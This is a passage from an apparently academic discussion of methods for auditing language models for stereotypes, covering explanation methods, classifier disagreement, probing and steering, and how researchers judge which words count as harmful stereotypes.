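Some auditing software already uses such detectors. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit from the American health company CVS Health that lets companies test a language model on their own prompts, and one of its measures uses a ready-made stereotype detector. According to King and colleagues, that detector struggles to generalise because its training data cover only a narrow range of stereotypes. Realistic prompts don't solve this, because the detector still applies what it learned from those data.

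### Where the words in *Invisible Influences* come from

The word lists in *Invisible Influences* look like the output of a bias detector, but the study trained no classifier. It obtained the words as follows:

1. The audited models answered questions, some of them while playing a persona such as "Gay teacher in rural school".
2. Older language tools, including BERT and Word2Vec, converted the text into embeddings.
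3. A score measured how close identities such as "Black woman" were to attributes such as leadership in those embeddings.
4. LIME estimated each word's effect on that score.

An influential word is one whose removal changes an association score. The audited model generated the word, but the association comes from BERT or Word2Vec, which learned it from other texts. If Word2Vec links "elite" with men, the word could affect the score of any answer that contains it, whichever model generated the answer.

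Many of the words also came from the prompts. In the persona experiment, the list for GPT-4o begins with "Immigrant", "Disability", "Gay", "Rural" and "Low-Income", which all appear in the descriptions of the personas it had to play. In the experiment without personas, the prompts covered combinations such as class, age and career wealth, and Claude's list includes "Class", "Age" and "Wealth/Income". A model that stayed on topic would produce much the same list.

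Even the direction of the score is unclear. *Invisible Influences* describes LLaMA-4's score of 0.452 for disability, region and access to education as an example of a stereotypical tendency in its introduction, but as strongly anti-stereotypical in its results section. It leaves comparison with human ratings to future work, so it doesn't establish which reading is right. The lists are best treated as a record of which words the scoring method responded to.

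### Texts in which the answer is known

In a real audit, an explanation is hard to check because nobody knows the correct list of words. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *GECOBench* by building a dataset, GECO, in which they decided which words carry gender. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote female, male and non-binary versions of each. For instance, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Aunt". The word "heart" appears in every version, so it cannot help to identify the gender.

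The dataset has two variants, each with 4,830 sentences. In one, only the words for the subject change, as in the example. In the other, every gendered word changes, so "Aunt" also becomes "Uncle". The first is harder for a classifier, which has to distinguish the subject's gender from other people's.

Wilming and colleagues trained versions of BERT to identify the gender and applied eight attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and two forms of SHAP. They scored each explanation by its mass accuracy:

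mass accuracy = Σ sⱼhⱼ

Here sⱼ is the attribution of word j, scaled so that the attributions in a sentence add up to 1, and hⱼ is 1 for words that carry gender and 0 for the rest. If "She" gets 0.5, "her" gets 0.2 and "heart" gets 0.3, the mass accuracy is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The measure allows a score of 1 for an explanation that attributes everything to "She", because the classifier may not need both gendered words.

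When only the subject's words changed, most methods scored below 0.25, meaning that more than three quarters of the credit went to words that revealed nothing about the answer. The trained versions of BERT were nevertheless right at least 90% of the time. Scores were often higher when all the gendered words changed. Integrated gradients scored highest of the attribution methods on every version of BERT, but none of the eight matched a simple covariance between each word's TF-IDF score and the label, which doesn't use the classifier.

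The comparison somewhat favours covariance, because Wilming and colleagues count a word as correct if it is associated with the label on its own, which is what covariance measures. This matters little for an audit, since the auditor also wants to know which words differ between groups. Published word lists may look better than these scores suggest, however, because they combine many texts. "She" would come up repeatedly, while the irrelevant words would vary from sentence to sentence.

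GECO also shows that how a classifier was trained affects the explanation. When all the gendered words changed, the four trained versions of BERT had accuracies between 98.7% and 99.8%, but the attributions fell on the right words more often in the two versions where only the word embeddings and the final layer had been updated. In one sentence, the same attribution method gave high importance to "she" in one version of BERT and to the name "Bella" in another.

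Wilming and colleagues attribute part of this to gender bias that BERT acquired in pretraining, and part to suppressors. A much smaller network with no pretraining produced better explanations, which fits the first idea. But that network also had a simpler structure, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

Auditors could make a similar test from their own data by taking replies written for one group, splitting them randomly in half, and inserting "diligent" into a fifth of the replies in one half. A method that can't put "diligent" near the top of its list of words is unlikely to find a real difference of that size.

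### Different classifiers, different words

Without a known answer, the next best test is whether different classifiers and methods produce the same words. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared classifiers on restaurant reviews, film reviews and fake hotel reviews. They ranked the words in each text by the classifier's own measure of importance and by LIME and SHAP. An SVM's own measure is the size of its weights. For BERT and an LSTM (an older kind of neural network), it is attention, which determines how much the network draws on each word.

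They print the top ten words for one restaurant review. Counting the shared words gives the following.

| Classifiers compared | Shared words, own measures | Shared words, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 6 | 7 |
| SVM and LSTM | 5 | 6 |
| SVM and BERT | 1 | 3 |
| LSTM and BERT | 5 | 4 |

The SVM and BERT had accuracies of 92.3% and 95.5% on the restaurant reviews, so both had clearly learned the task. But when their top words were ranked, using a different measure for each classifier, the two lists shared only the word "quick", and BERT's included a full stop.

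The words identified as cues also depend on the explanation method. The ten words with the largest SVM weights and LIME's top ten words for the same SVM had only five in common. One likely reason is that a weight shows the effect of a one-unit increase in a word's feature value, while LIME estimates the effect of removing the word from a single review.

Across the three tasks, Lai and colleagues found that the SVM and XGBoost shared more important words with each other than with the neural networks. LIME and SHAP tended to make different classifiers' lists of important words more alike. Shorter lists did not agree better, even when they contained only the top word, and classifiers didn't always rely on more similar words when they gave a text the same label.

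These lists are for single texts, and lists for a whole audit might agree better. Still, if an auditor gets the same words from logistic regression and an SVM, that is fairly weak confirmation because the methods are so similar. Agreement between a linear classifier and a neural network would be more convincing.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues report that 84% of the practitioners they interviewed had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training neural networks so that explanation methods agree more. That may help people who need one consistent explanation of a system they use, but in an audit it would remove a useful warning, because agreement trained into the classifier is not evidence about the text.

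King and colleagues found that agreement between LIME and SHAP is somewhat useful for judging whether LIME has picked out the right word, even when the detector hasn't been trained to make them agree. They compared the two methods' scores for each sentence using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same pattern. The average was 0.71 when LIME's top word was the marked one and 0.55 when it wasn't. Agreement was much less useful for judging whether the detector had labelled the sentence correctly, with a correlation of 0.18.

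*Bias lens*, another bias detector, combines nine explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and attention. These methods could all be picking up the same quirk of the training text, as could the three methods that agreed about the Bengali comments.

### Language models as untrained judges

Some studies ask a language model to guess the group instead of training a classifier. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed inkblots and abstract art to people and to two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B. In one task, they asked for the participants' own associations, with the models playing members of a group. In the other, they asked what members of each group, such as women and men, would see. Each answer consisted of three objects, three concepts and a feeling. Both models then guessed the group from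 those words alone.

The table gives their accuracy on the predictions about women and men, where the chance level is 50%.

| Who made the predictions | GPT-4o mini as judge | Llama as judge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9% | 71.0% | 13.9 |
| Llama | 90.4% | 79.5% | 10.9 |
| People | 74.8% | 63.8% | 11.0 |

The same answers from GPT-4o mini look very different or moderately different depending on which model judges them. GPT-4o mini was also 11 points better than Llama at judging the answers from people and Llama's own, so at most about three points of its lead on its own answers could come from recognising its own stereotypes. With 12 pictures and 80 answers per picture from each model, a difference that small could easily be chance.

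The two accuracies are consistent, because accuracy only sets a minimum for how different the answers are, and Llama detected less of the difference.

More seriously, an untrained judge has to rely on what it already associates with each group, whereas a trained classifier learns from the labels which group uses a cue more often. Suppose 60% of women's answers and 40% of men's mention storms. A trained classifier would guess "woman" when an answer mentions a storm and be right 60% of the time. A judge that associates storms with men would be right only 40% of the time, although the difference is the same. High accuracy from an untrained judge shows that the answers differ in ways that match its associations, but low accuracy could mean either no difference or a difference in the opposite direction.

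This is an advantage for some purposes. If a judge can guess the group without seeing any examples, the differences probably match widely shared ideas about the group. A trained classifier's accuracy can't show that. But the judge's top words would be a poor guide to unfamiliar biases.

Zhao and colleagues used two judges to avoid biases specific to one classifier. They argue that the models' predictions really are more stereotyped than people's, because both judges separated the models' predictions more easily for gender and for all four other comparisons, such as Republicans and Democrats. That ranking seems sound, but each percentage depends on the judge. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it might appear, because both judges learned from similar text and may have the same stereotypes. A classifier trained on the answers would be a useful third check.

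The models' own associations were much harder to separate by gender, with accuracies between 50.7% and 59.9%. The questions about what women and men would see also included a false statement that research had found differences between the groups. Like a portrayal experiment, that task encourages stereotypes, so its results are weak evidence of how either model would answer an ordinary request.

### Checks for an audit

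Several inexpensive checks can reveal whether a result depends on the classifier. The most basic is the permutation test, already suggested for the library audits, which repeats the whole analysis, including any selection of words, with shuffled group labels. If the average accuracy is still well above chance, the procedure has a fault. After m shuffles, of which k did at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

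p = (1 + k) / (1 + m)

If four of 999 shuffles match the real result, p is 0.005. The auditor can also record the largest weight in each shuffled run. If it stays below 1.2 in 95% of the runs, a weight above 1.2 on the real data is unlikely to be luck, however many words the table contains. When the same name appears in several replies, those replies should change groups together. Otherwise the shuffling breaks up patterns that belong to the name and makes the real result look more significant than it is. Like other significance tests, shuffling does not identify suppressors.

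Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 for probes, which are small classifiers that predict something, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal numbers. They gave every word an arbitrary label and trained the probe to predict it. A probe that does well on this task can memorise individual words, so its success on the real task is less informative. They called the difference between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks selectivity.

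The equivalent test in an audit is to divide the names into two arbitrary groups, each with equal numbers of women's and men's names, and train the classifier to predict the group. If replies to the same names appear in both the training and test data, the classifier may succeed by recognising patterns in the replies to particular names. Suppose it predicts the user's gender with 70% accuracy and the arbitrary group with 62%. More than half of its accuracy above chance on gender could then come from individual names. Testing on new names, as suggested for the GlobalBias profiles, removes the problem.

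Retraining on different samples shows how stable the top words are. The auditor draws several hundred samples from the original replies, each the same size as the original set and allowing repeats, and retrains the classifier on each. Neural networks are also worth retraining from different random starts. In GECO's harder task, the small network without earlier training averaged 85.1% over five such runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, so a single run could have been far from the average.

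Researchers can guard against the Rashomon effect by using several types of classifier, and against most of the other problems by comparing the words' raw frequencies. For example, the accuracies and weights differed between the two analyses of the library emails, but the shares of replies containing "dear" were nearly the same. A published list should therefore give each word's frequency in both groups next to its weight.

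The last check is to remove a word and retrain the classifier. In the earlier example with "warm" and "caring", the best classifier is right for 72.5% of the references when it can use both words. Removing "warm" lowers this accuracy to 60%, but removing "caring" does not change it, although the audited model uses "caring" twice as often for women. Removing both lowers it to 50%. Accuracy may thus stay the same only because the classifier can use another word instead, so it makes sense to remove related words together. This check is most useful for suspected artefacts. If accuracy falls to chance once the greeting is removed, the classifier had found little else.

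### Changing the audited model itself

All of these checks examine the finished text. Researchers with access to the audited model's internals can also change how it represents the user and see whether its replies change.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, wrote prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class. They trained linear probes to recover these attributes from the activations (the internal numbers a model calculates as it reads) of four open models. The probes also worked when users gave only their names. For Magistral, a French model, the probes' AUC was 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from surnames common among Black or white Americans.

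A successful probe shows that the information is present, which doesn't mean that the model uses it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore added the direction that the probe had found to the activations while the model was writing:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction for gender, race or class, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. When the model was asked to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, increasing α along the race direction steadily shifted its answers from one country to the other. The gender direction similarly changed its guesses about whether the user was called Luna or Max.

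These questions are almost directly about the user's identity, so it would be surprising if the direction had no effect on the answers. A more relevant test for an audit would be to request a job reference without giving a name, steer the model along the gender direction, and count how often "warm" appears. If the word became steadily more common as the steering increased, while a random direction of the same length had no such effect, the auditor would have evidence that the model's representation of the person's gender influences the word. This test would not use a group classifier, and it would complement a name-swap audit, which shows that the name matters but not whether it matters because of gender, age or social class.

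Steering still depends on a probe, which is a classifier with its own biases. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes that identified users' stated age group, gender, race and economic status with 100% accuracy. But in longer conversations about neutral topics, where users had said nothing about their age, the probes for Llama and Gemma tended to predict "child". A probe's weights can also include suppressors, and steering along those weights would then change things unrelated to the user's identity. Steering along the difference between two groups' average activations would be safer.

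The probes did detect stereotyping that was absent from the models' answers. When users mentioned interests stereotypically associated with Asian people, such as a love of miso soup, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. Yet when users asked directly about their own identity, none of the three models named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. The library audit also included Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but did not establish whether the models had detected the users' race. Probes like these could help to answer that.

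Steering worked well when Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed the models towards the identity that a user had stated, but when they pushed too hard, the answers consisted only of the group's name. Pushing the models towards "no information" was less successful, and the models' answers to indirect questions, such as requests for a story about the user's culture, mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This limits auditors, who would like to compare each reply with what the model would have written if it had made no assumption about the user. When a model's weights are not public, only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can run the experiment.

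## Who decides that a word is a stereotype

A cue can pass all of these checks and still be harmless. Even if the checks show that the audited model calls women warm more often, someone still has to decide whether that is a stereotype, and this is usually the researcher, who has just read the list.

Researchers sometimes misjudge what other people consider stereotypical. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people in the United States whether 80 objects were stereotypically associated with women, men or neither. More than half of those asked saw a stereotype in 13 of the objects, including handbags and ties, and nobody saw one in 18 others. Earlier research on image recognition had counted it as stereotyping when a program wrongly detected forks and spoons in pictures of women, or keyboards in pictures of men. But only one person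 in 26 linked forks with women, and nobody linked spoons or keyboards with either sex.

### Grounds for a verdict

For a firmer basis than intuition, researchers can start from stereotypes that psychologists have already recorded. Cheng and colleagues took their lists from a 2013 study by Ghavami and Peplau. Nobody can adjust such a list to fit the results, because it exists before the audited model writes anything. But it becomes outdated, and it covers only one country.

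Scholarship on tropes, the stock images of film, news and fiction, gives a richer account of where an image came from and whom it has hurt, but someone has to match each word to a trope.

Many psychologists use the stereotype content model, which Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002. It places each group on two scales, warmth (do they mean well?) and competence (can they act on their intentions?). Ostrow and Lopez (2025) explain in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* that later research found that groups people see as low on both scales more often face contempt, harassment and neglect.

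Theories of conversation are more useful for greetings and forms of address. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, speakers take more care not to impose on listeners who are more powerful or less familiar. In accommodation theory, which Howard Giles started, people shift their speech towards that of someone whose approval they want, and away from that of someone they want to keep at a distance.

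The table applies these grounds to three cues from the portrayal experiments and the library audit.

| Ground | "resilient", for Black women | "dear", in replies to women | "hijab", for Middle Eastern women |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of recorded stereotypes | Missing from the list used, so no stereotype | A greeting, not a trait | Depends on whether the list includes religious dress |
| Tropes | The "Strong Black Woman" | A patronising endearment, if the reader misses that it is a greeting | The assumption that Middle Eastern people are all devout Muslims |
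| Warmth and competence | High competence, so favourable | Warm, if the reader misses that it is a greeting | Neither |
| Politeness and accommodation | Not relevant | Respect or distance | Not relevant |

Whether "resilient" is harmless, damaging or flattering depends on the criterion used. Ostrow and Lopez's method counted the word as a sign of competence, although they point out that it also alludes to past discrimination.

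Accommodation, or matching the style of the email, doesn't explain why Llama-3.1 used formal greetings more often for women than for men, because the library emails all opened with "Dear librarian" regardless of the sender. Politeness theory allows two explanations, that the model showed women more respect or that it kept them at more of a distance. The theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily, since fewer formal greetings for women might mean less respect or more friendliness.

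### When praise is a stereotype

In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a standard sentiment program gave GPT-4's descriptions an average score of 0.83 on a scale from −1 to 1, and rated none of the top words in the main table as negative. The team argues that even compliments such as "resilient" do damage by reducing a varied group of people to one story. Expecting Black women to be strong makes their hardship seem normal and leaves its causes unaddressed. Researchers have also linked the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behaviour. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) similarly argues that favourable stereotypes dictate the roles people may play.

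This is a good case against the ideal but weaker evidence about language models, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether reading the word in generated text adds to the pressure. An experiment with images gives some idea of what to expect. Wang, Bai and colleagues randomly assigned people to see search results with mistakes that fitted a gender stereotype, contradicted one or were unrelated to one. Mistakes that fitted a stereotype felt more harmful, especially to women, but caused little immediate change in participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

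Developers may have overlooked flattering stereotypes because their instructions to raters didn't cover them. Cheng and colleagues note that in the instructions OpenAI published for an earlier model, the closest criterion was "Denigrates a protected class". A rater applying that criterion would have had no reason to mark down a flattering stereotype.

### Demography, the request and hindsight

Some of the differences between groups in a model's writing also exist in the real population. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore asked their raters separately whether each association in the stories reinforces a harmful stereotype and whether it is frequent in the real world. They argue that even if people with low incomes have less schooling on average, a model that keeps making its poor characters badly educated can add to the stigma of being poor.

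Only some words can be defended on demographic grounds. A census can show how many people farm or belong to a religion, but not how many are resilient. A model may also be wrong about a group. In the inkblot study by Zhao and colleagues, for example, the models' predictions about groups differed considerably from what people in those groups reported seeing.

A difference in wording between groups can also follow from the request. Someone who asks for a portrait of a Middle Eastern woman has made her background relevant, and a headscarf in one such portrait is unremarkable. The objection to "hijab" is about how often the word appears across many portraits and what else the model writes about these women.

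Hindsight is a more serious problem, because a theory chosen after reading the list can explain almost any word. It is hard to imagine a list that would have led Cheng and colleagues to a different conclusion. They connect "petite" with exotic and submissive images of Asian women, and "blue" and "blonde" with a racist ideal of white beauty. They take neutral words for white people and men, such as "good" and "friendly", as evidence that the model treats these groups as the default. Even words that contradict a stereotype fit their argument. GPT-3.5 had "independent" among its top words only for women. Citing the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should keep their remarks relevant, they argue that this implies an independent woman is worth remarking on.

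The researchers were free to decide which trope explained which word, although the tropes were in print before GPT-4 existed and the choice of default groups came from earlier theory. People are good at finding such explanations. When Wang, Bai and colleagues asked why cats might be stereotypically female, participants mentioned the "cat lady", women's supposed preference for cats over dogs, and the use of "kitten" and "cougar" for women.

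### Adapting to a role the user has stated

The librarian models used "research" more for faculty than for undergraduates, after taking other words into account. Wang and colleagues, who ran the audit, regard such differences as accommodation. A professor's stated role gives the model information about what would help, and human librarians use such information all the time. Ignoring the role would be bad service if the user had written "I'm a first-year student, so please keep it simple".

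The library users didn't ask for anything like that. Their role appeared in a line under their name, and many of them wanted the population of a city in two particular years, which is the same for everyone. If the reply to a faculty member mentions a useful research database and the reply to an undergraduate doesn't, the undergraduate has received less help, perhaps because of an assumption that students don't do research. Missing a useful source could hurt the undergraduate far more than a difference in tone would.

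Researchers could help settle the matter by showing undergraduates and professors both versions of a reply without revealing which was meant for whom. If each group preferred its own version, the model would be adapting well. If everyone preferred the professor's version, the undergraduates would be getting worse service. The same test would work for women and men, but the case for adapting to gender is weaker, because a user who signs an email has given only a name, and the model has to guess what it implies.

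### What 247 raters thought

For StereoTales, Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 British participants to judge which associations were harmful instead of deciding themselves. Each participant rated 50 associations described in plain language, such as that characters with low incomes more often had only a basic education. Each association received about eight ratings and counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

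With so few ratings, one person can decide whether an association counts as harmful. The association of rural life with being retired counts as harmful, although its average rating was only 2.9. For example, seven ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 would give that average and a median of 4. If one of the 4s had been a 2, the median would have been 2 and the association would have counted as benign.

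The averages also suggest that raters were not always thinking of established stereotypes. The link between coming from Oceania (a category that includes Australia and New Zealand) and having little education averaged 4.6, while the link between being Jewish and having a high income averaged 3.6, despite the long history of that prejudice. If individual ratings vary by about 1.2 points, each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so chance may explain part of the gap. Some raters may also have judged how insulting the association sounded. Religion alone didn't determine the ratings. The link between being Muslim and being an immigrant averaged 4.3, and the link between being Christian and being a citizen averaged 3.0.

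Le Jeune and colleagues gave the same task to the 23 models that had written the stories. Across the 1,580 associations, the models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.64. Models rated associations involving age, education, income, religion or immigration as less harmful than people did, and rated those involving gender as more harmful. These gaps were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but they were similar across developers. An auditor who relied on a model's judgement would be slightly too lenient about class and religion and slightly too strict about gender. Education, employment and income are also among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the models' own stories.

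On a simpler measure, how often a model and the panel agreed on "harmful" or "benign", the best models reached 85%. A judge that called everything benign would have done about as well, since about 85% of the associations were benign.

The panel was 89.9% white and entirely based in Britain. Le Jeune and colleagues chose one country because people with opposing cultural assumptions would give polarised ratings and make the result less clear. They accept that British raters will miss some stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere. But polarised ratings would have been informative, since they would show who objects to an association and who doesn't. Eight people from the British public will rarely include anyone Jewish, even when they are asked about Jews.

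### Survey answers and generated text

Ostrow and Lopez asked 97 people, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama 2 model how society sees seven groups, including bisexual, nonbinary and heterosexual people. The people and models rated each group's warmth and competence, chose one word for it from a list, and gave keywords of their own. GPT's and Llama's ratings placed the groups in positions relative to one another that closely resembled those in the human ratings, but the models' scores were more favourable. For nonbinary people, the most common human keywords were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak", while GPT's were "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive".

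Next, the models wrote 50 descriptions and stories for each group, and Ostrow and Lopez counted words related to warmth and competence. These counts matched the survey less well, although the groups' relative competence was still similar. Ostrow and Lopez found the clearest stereotypes by reading the texts, where minority characters repeatedly suffered for their identity. For example, villagers called a bisexual character "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals". This was the most troubling pattern, but the chosen theory could not measure it because its two scales do not cover hardship.

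The study also shows that a top word can mean little in a small collection. GPT's most distinctive words included "dragon" for men and "mountains" for women and for lesbians, possibly because of one or two adventure stories.

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, looked for stereotype content that the warmth and competence scales leave out. They gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral 1,366 terms for 87 social categories, such as nurses and Buddhists, and asked for 50 characteristics that most Americans would attribute to each. Warmth and competence covered only 54% to 63% of the answers. A taxonomy of 14 dimensions, which splits both scales into finer parts and adds dimensions such as health, emotion and appearance, covered 88% to 94%. Religious words belong to the "Beliefs" dimension, which accounted for 7% to 10% of the answers.

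The taxonomy can reveal differences that a count of positive words would miss. GPT-3.5's answers about women concerned sociability more often than its answers about men did, even though it portrayed both groups as similarly sociable. But Nicolas and Caliskan define a stereotype as any characteristic associated with a social category, whether or not it is inaccurate or harmful. The taxonomy's dimensions are broad enough to cover nine in ten answers, so they will also cover most of what anyone might say about a person. The fact that a word fits one of them is therefore no evidence that the word is inaccurate or harmful.

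### Cues chosen before reading the text

Hindsight would matter less if researchers chose the cues from a theory before seeing the text. *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli, 2025) draws its cues from research on linguistic abstraction. People tend to use abstract language for behaviour that fits a stereotype ("she is aggressive") and concrete language for behaviour that doesn't ("she kicks him"), because abstract wording makes the behaviour sound like part of someone's nature.

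Sommerauer and colleagues collected 710 pairs of a group and a trait from a Reddit thread in which people named stereotypes that were true of themselves. Six open models wrote short texts about, for instance, a German who is always on time, one who is not always on time, and one with a random trait such as hating mice. The models wrote either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 11 personas, such as a conservative or a baby boomer. The researchers scored each text from 1 to 5 for concreteness and specificity, and measured its share of negations. Texts that fitted the stereotype should have been the least concrete.

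All three Qwen models used significantly more concrete language for the stereotype than for its negation, the opposite of the prediction. For the largest model, writing as an assistant, concreteness averaged 2.99 for the stereotype, 2.93 for its negation and 2.96 for the random trait. The personas made little difference, even when a model writing as a millennial described a millennial.

Sommerauer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all the texts are abstract enough to convey stereotypes. This doesn't follow, because the theory concerns a difference between texts and sets no level of concreteness below which a text is biased. If the models describe a German who hates mice as abstractly as a punctual German, the more likely explanation is that they write everything that way. Texts about people with no stated group would have provided a baseline. Sommerauer and colleagues also read a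 sample of the texts and noticed a recurring theme of resilience in the face of hardship for marginalised groups, which their three measures could not detect.

*Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) uses a longer set of cues, including whether a sentence names a group, whether it refers to the whole group or one person, whether it uses a noun ("Asians") or another form, and whether it describes a lasting trait or a single event. Two people annotated 100 stereotypical sentences about race or gender and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement). Llama 3.3 70B identified the cues with an average accuracy of 81%. Görge and colleagues combined the cues into a score by fitting a linear regression to an earlier human ranking of how strongly each sentence stereotypes.

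One indicator, words such as "typically", got a weight in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. Görge and colleagues suspected that the data contained too few examples, and removed the indicator. They then reported that the remaining weights agreed completely with the theory, and that this "strongly confirms" their approach. This agreement is much weaker evidence because they had removed the exception. The remaining weights could also have misleading signs, like the weight of "caring" in the earlier example.

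The score measures form, so it doesn't distinguish a vicious claim from a mild one. "Blacks don't get into nature very much" and "Black people will steal anything" both score 0.629. By the same logic, "Black women are resilient" should score the same as "Black women are lazy". Every sentence in the study was stereotypical, so the results also don't show whether harmless text would score low.

### Making the verdict testable

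An auditor could test how readily raters see stereotypes by mixing the 20 top cues with 20 neutral words that are equally common overall and whose frequency does not differ between the groups. If raters called 12 of the cues and nine of the neutral words stereotypes, most of the 12 would probably reflect the raters' readiness to see stereotypes. Wang, Bai and colleagues had this safeguard because they asked about every object in an image collection, including neutral ones such as traffic lights and carrots.

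Hiding the group is harder, since nobody can say whether "resilient" is a stereotype without knowing whom it describes. Researchers can instead hide which association the model produced. They could ask half the raters to consider a model that uses "resilient" more for Black women, and the other half to consider one that uses it more for white men. Similar harm ratings would mean that the raters objected to the word itself or to any difference between groups. Eloundou and colleagues hid the groups from GPT-4o when it judged pairs of ChatGPT replies. Similarly, in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), twelve volunteers rated images from stereotypical, neutral and anti-stereotypical prompts in random order, without knowing which prompt had produced which image. They did know which stereotype was at issue for each image, and they came from the researchers' own group.

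Members of a group may recognise slights that others miss. In the dialect research by Fleisig and colleagues, native speakers judged the chatbot's replies to their own variety of English. By contrast, only 2% of Ostrow and Lopez's participants (about two people) were nonbinary. However, in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), members of stereotyped groups reported much more distress, and less confidence in how others value their group, after trying to provoke discriminatory replies. Rating a word like "resilient" should be less distressing.

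Group members also don't always object to what a researcher would call bias. In one experiment by Wang, Bai and colleagues, men tended to find it more harmful when a program wrongly detected cosmetics on men than on women. A developer who followed their ratings would enforce the norm that men don't wear cosmetics. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that felt harm cannot be the only guide.

Writing down specific criteria beforehand would limit hindsight. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) used a language model as the judge and instructed it to go by "common societal perceptions", and two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 labels. This is a written criterion, but it leaves the model to determine what society perceives. The team with the job references could be stricter and agree in advance to call a word a stereotype only if it names a trait that published research already links to women,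 and if most of the women on a panel consider the link harmful. "Warm" might well meet both conditions. "Dear" would fail the first because it is a greeting, so a team that also cared about unequal courtesy would need a separate rule for it.
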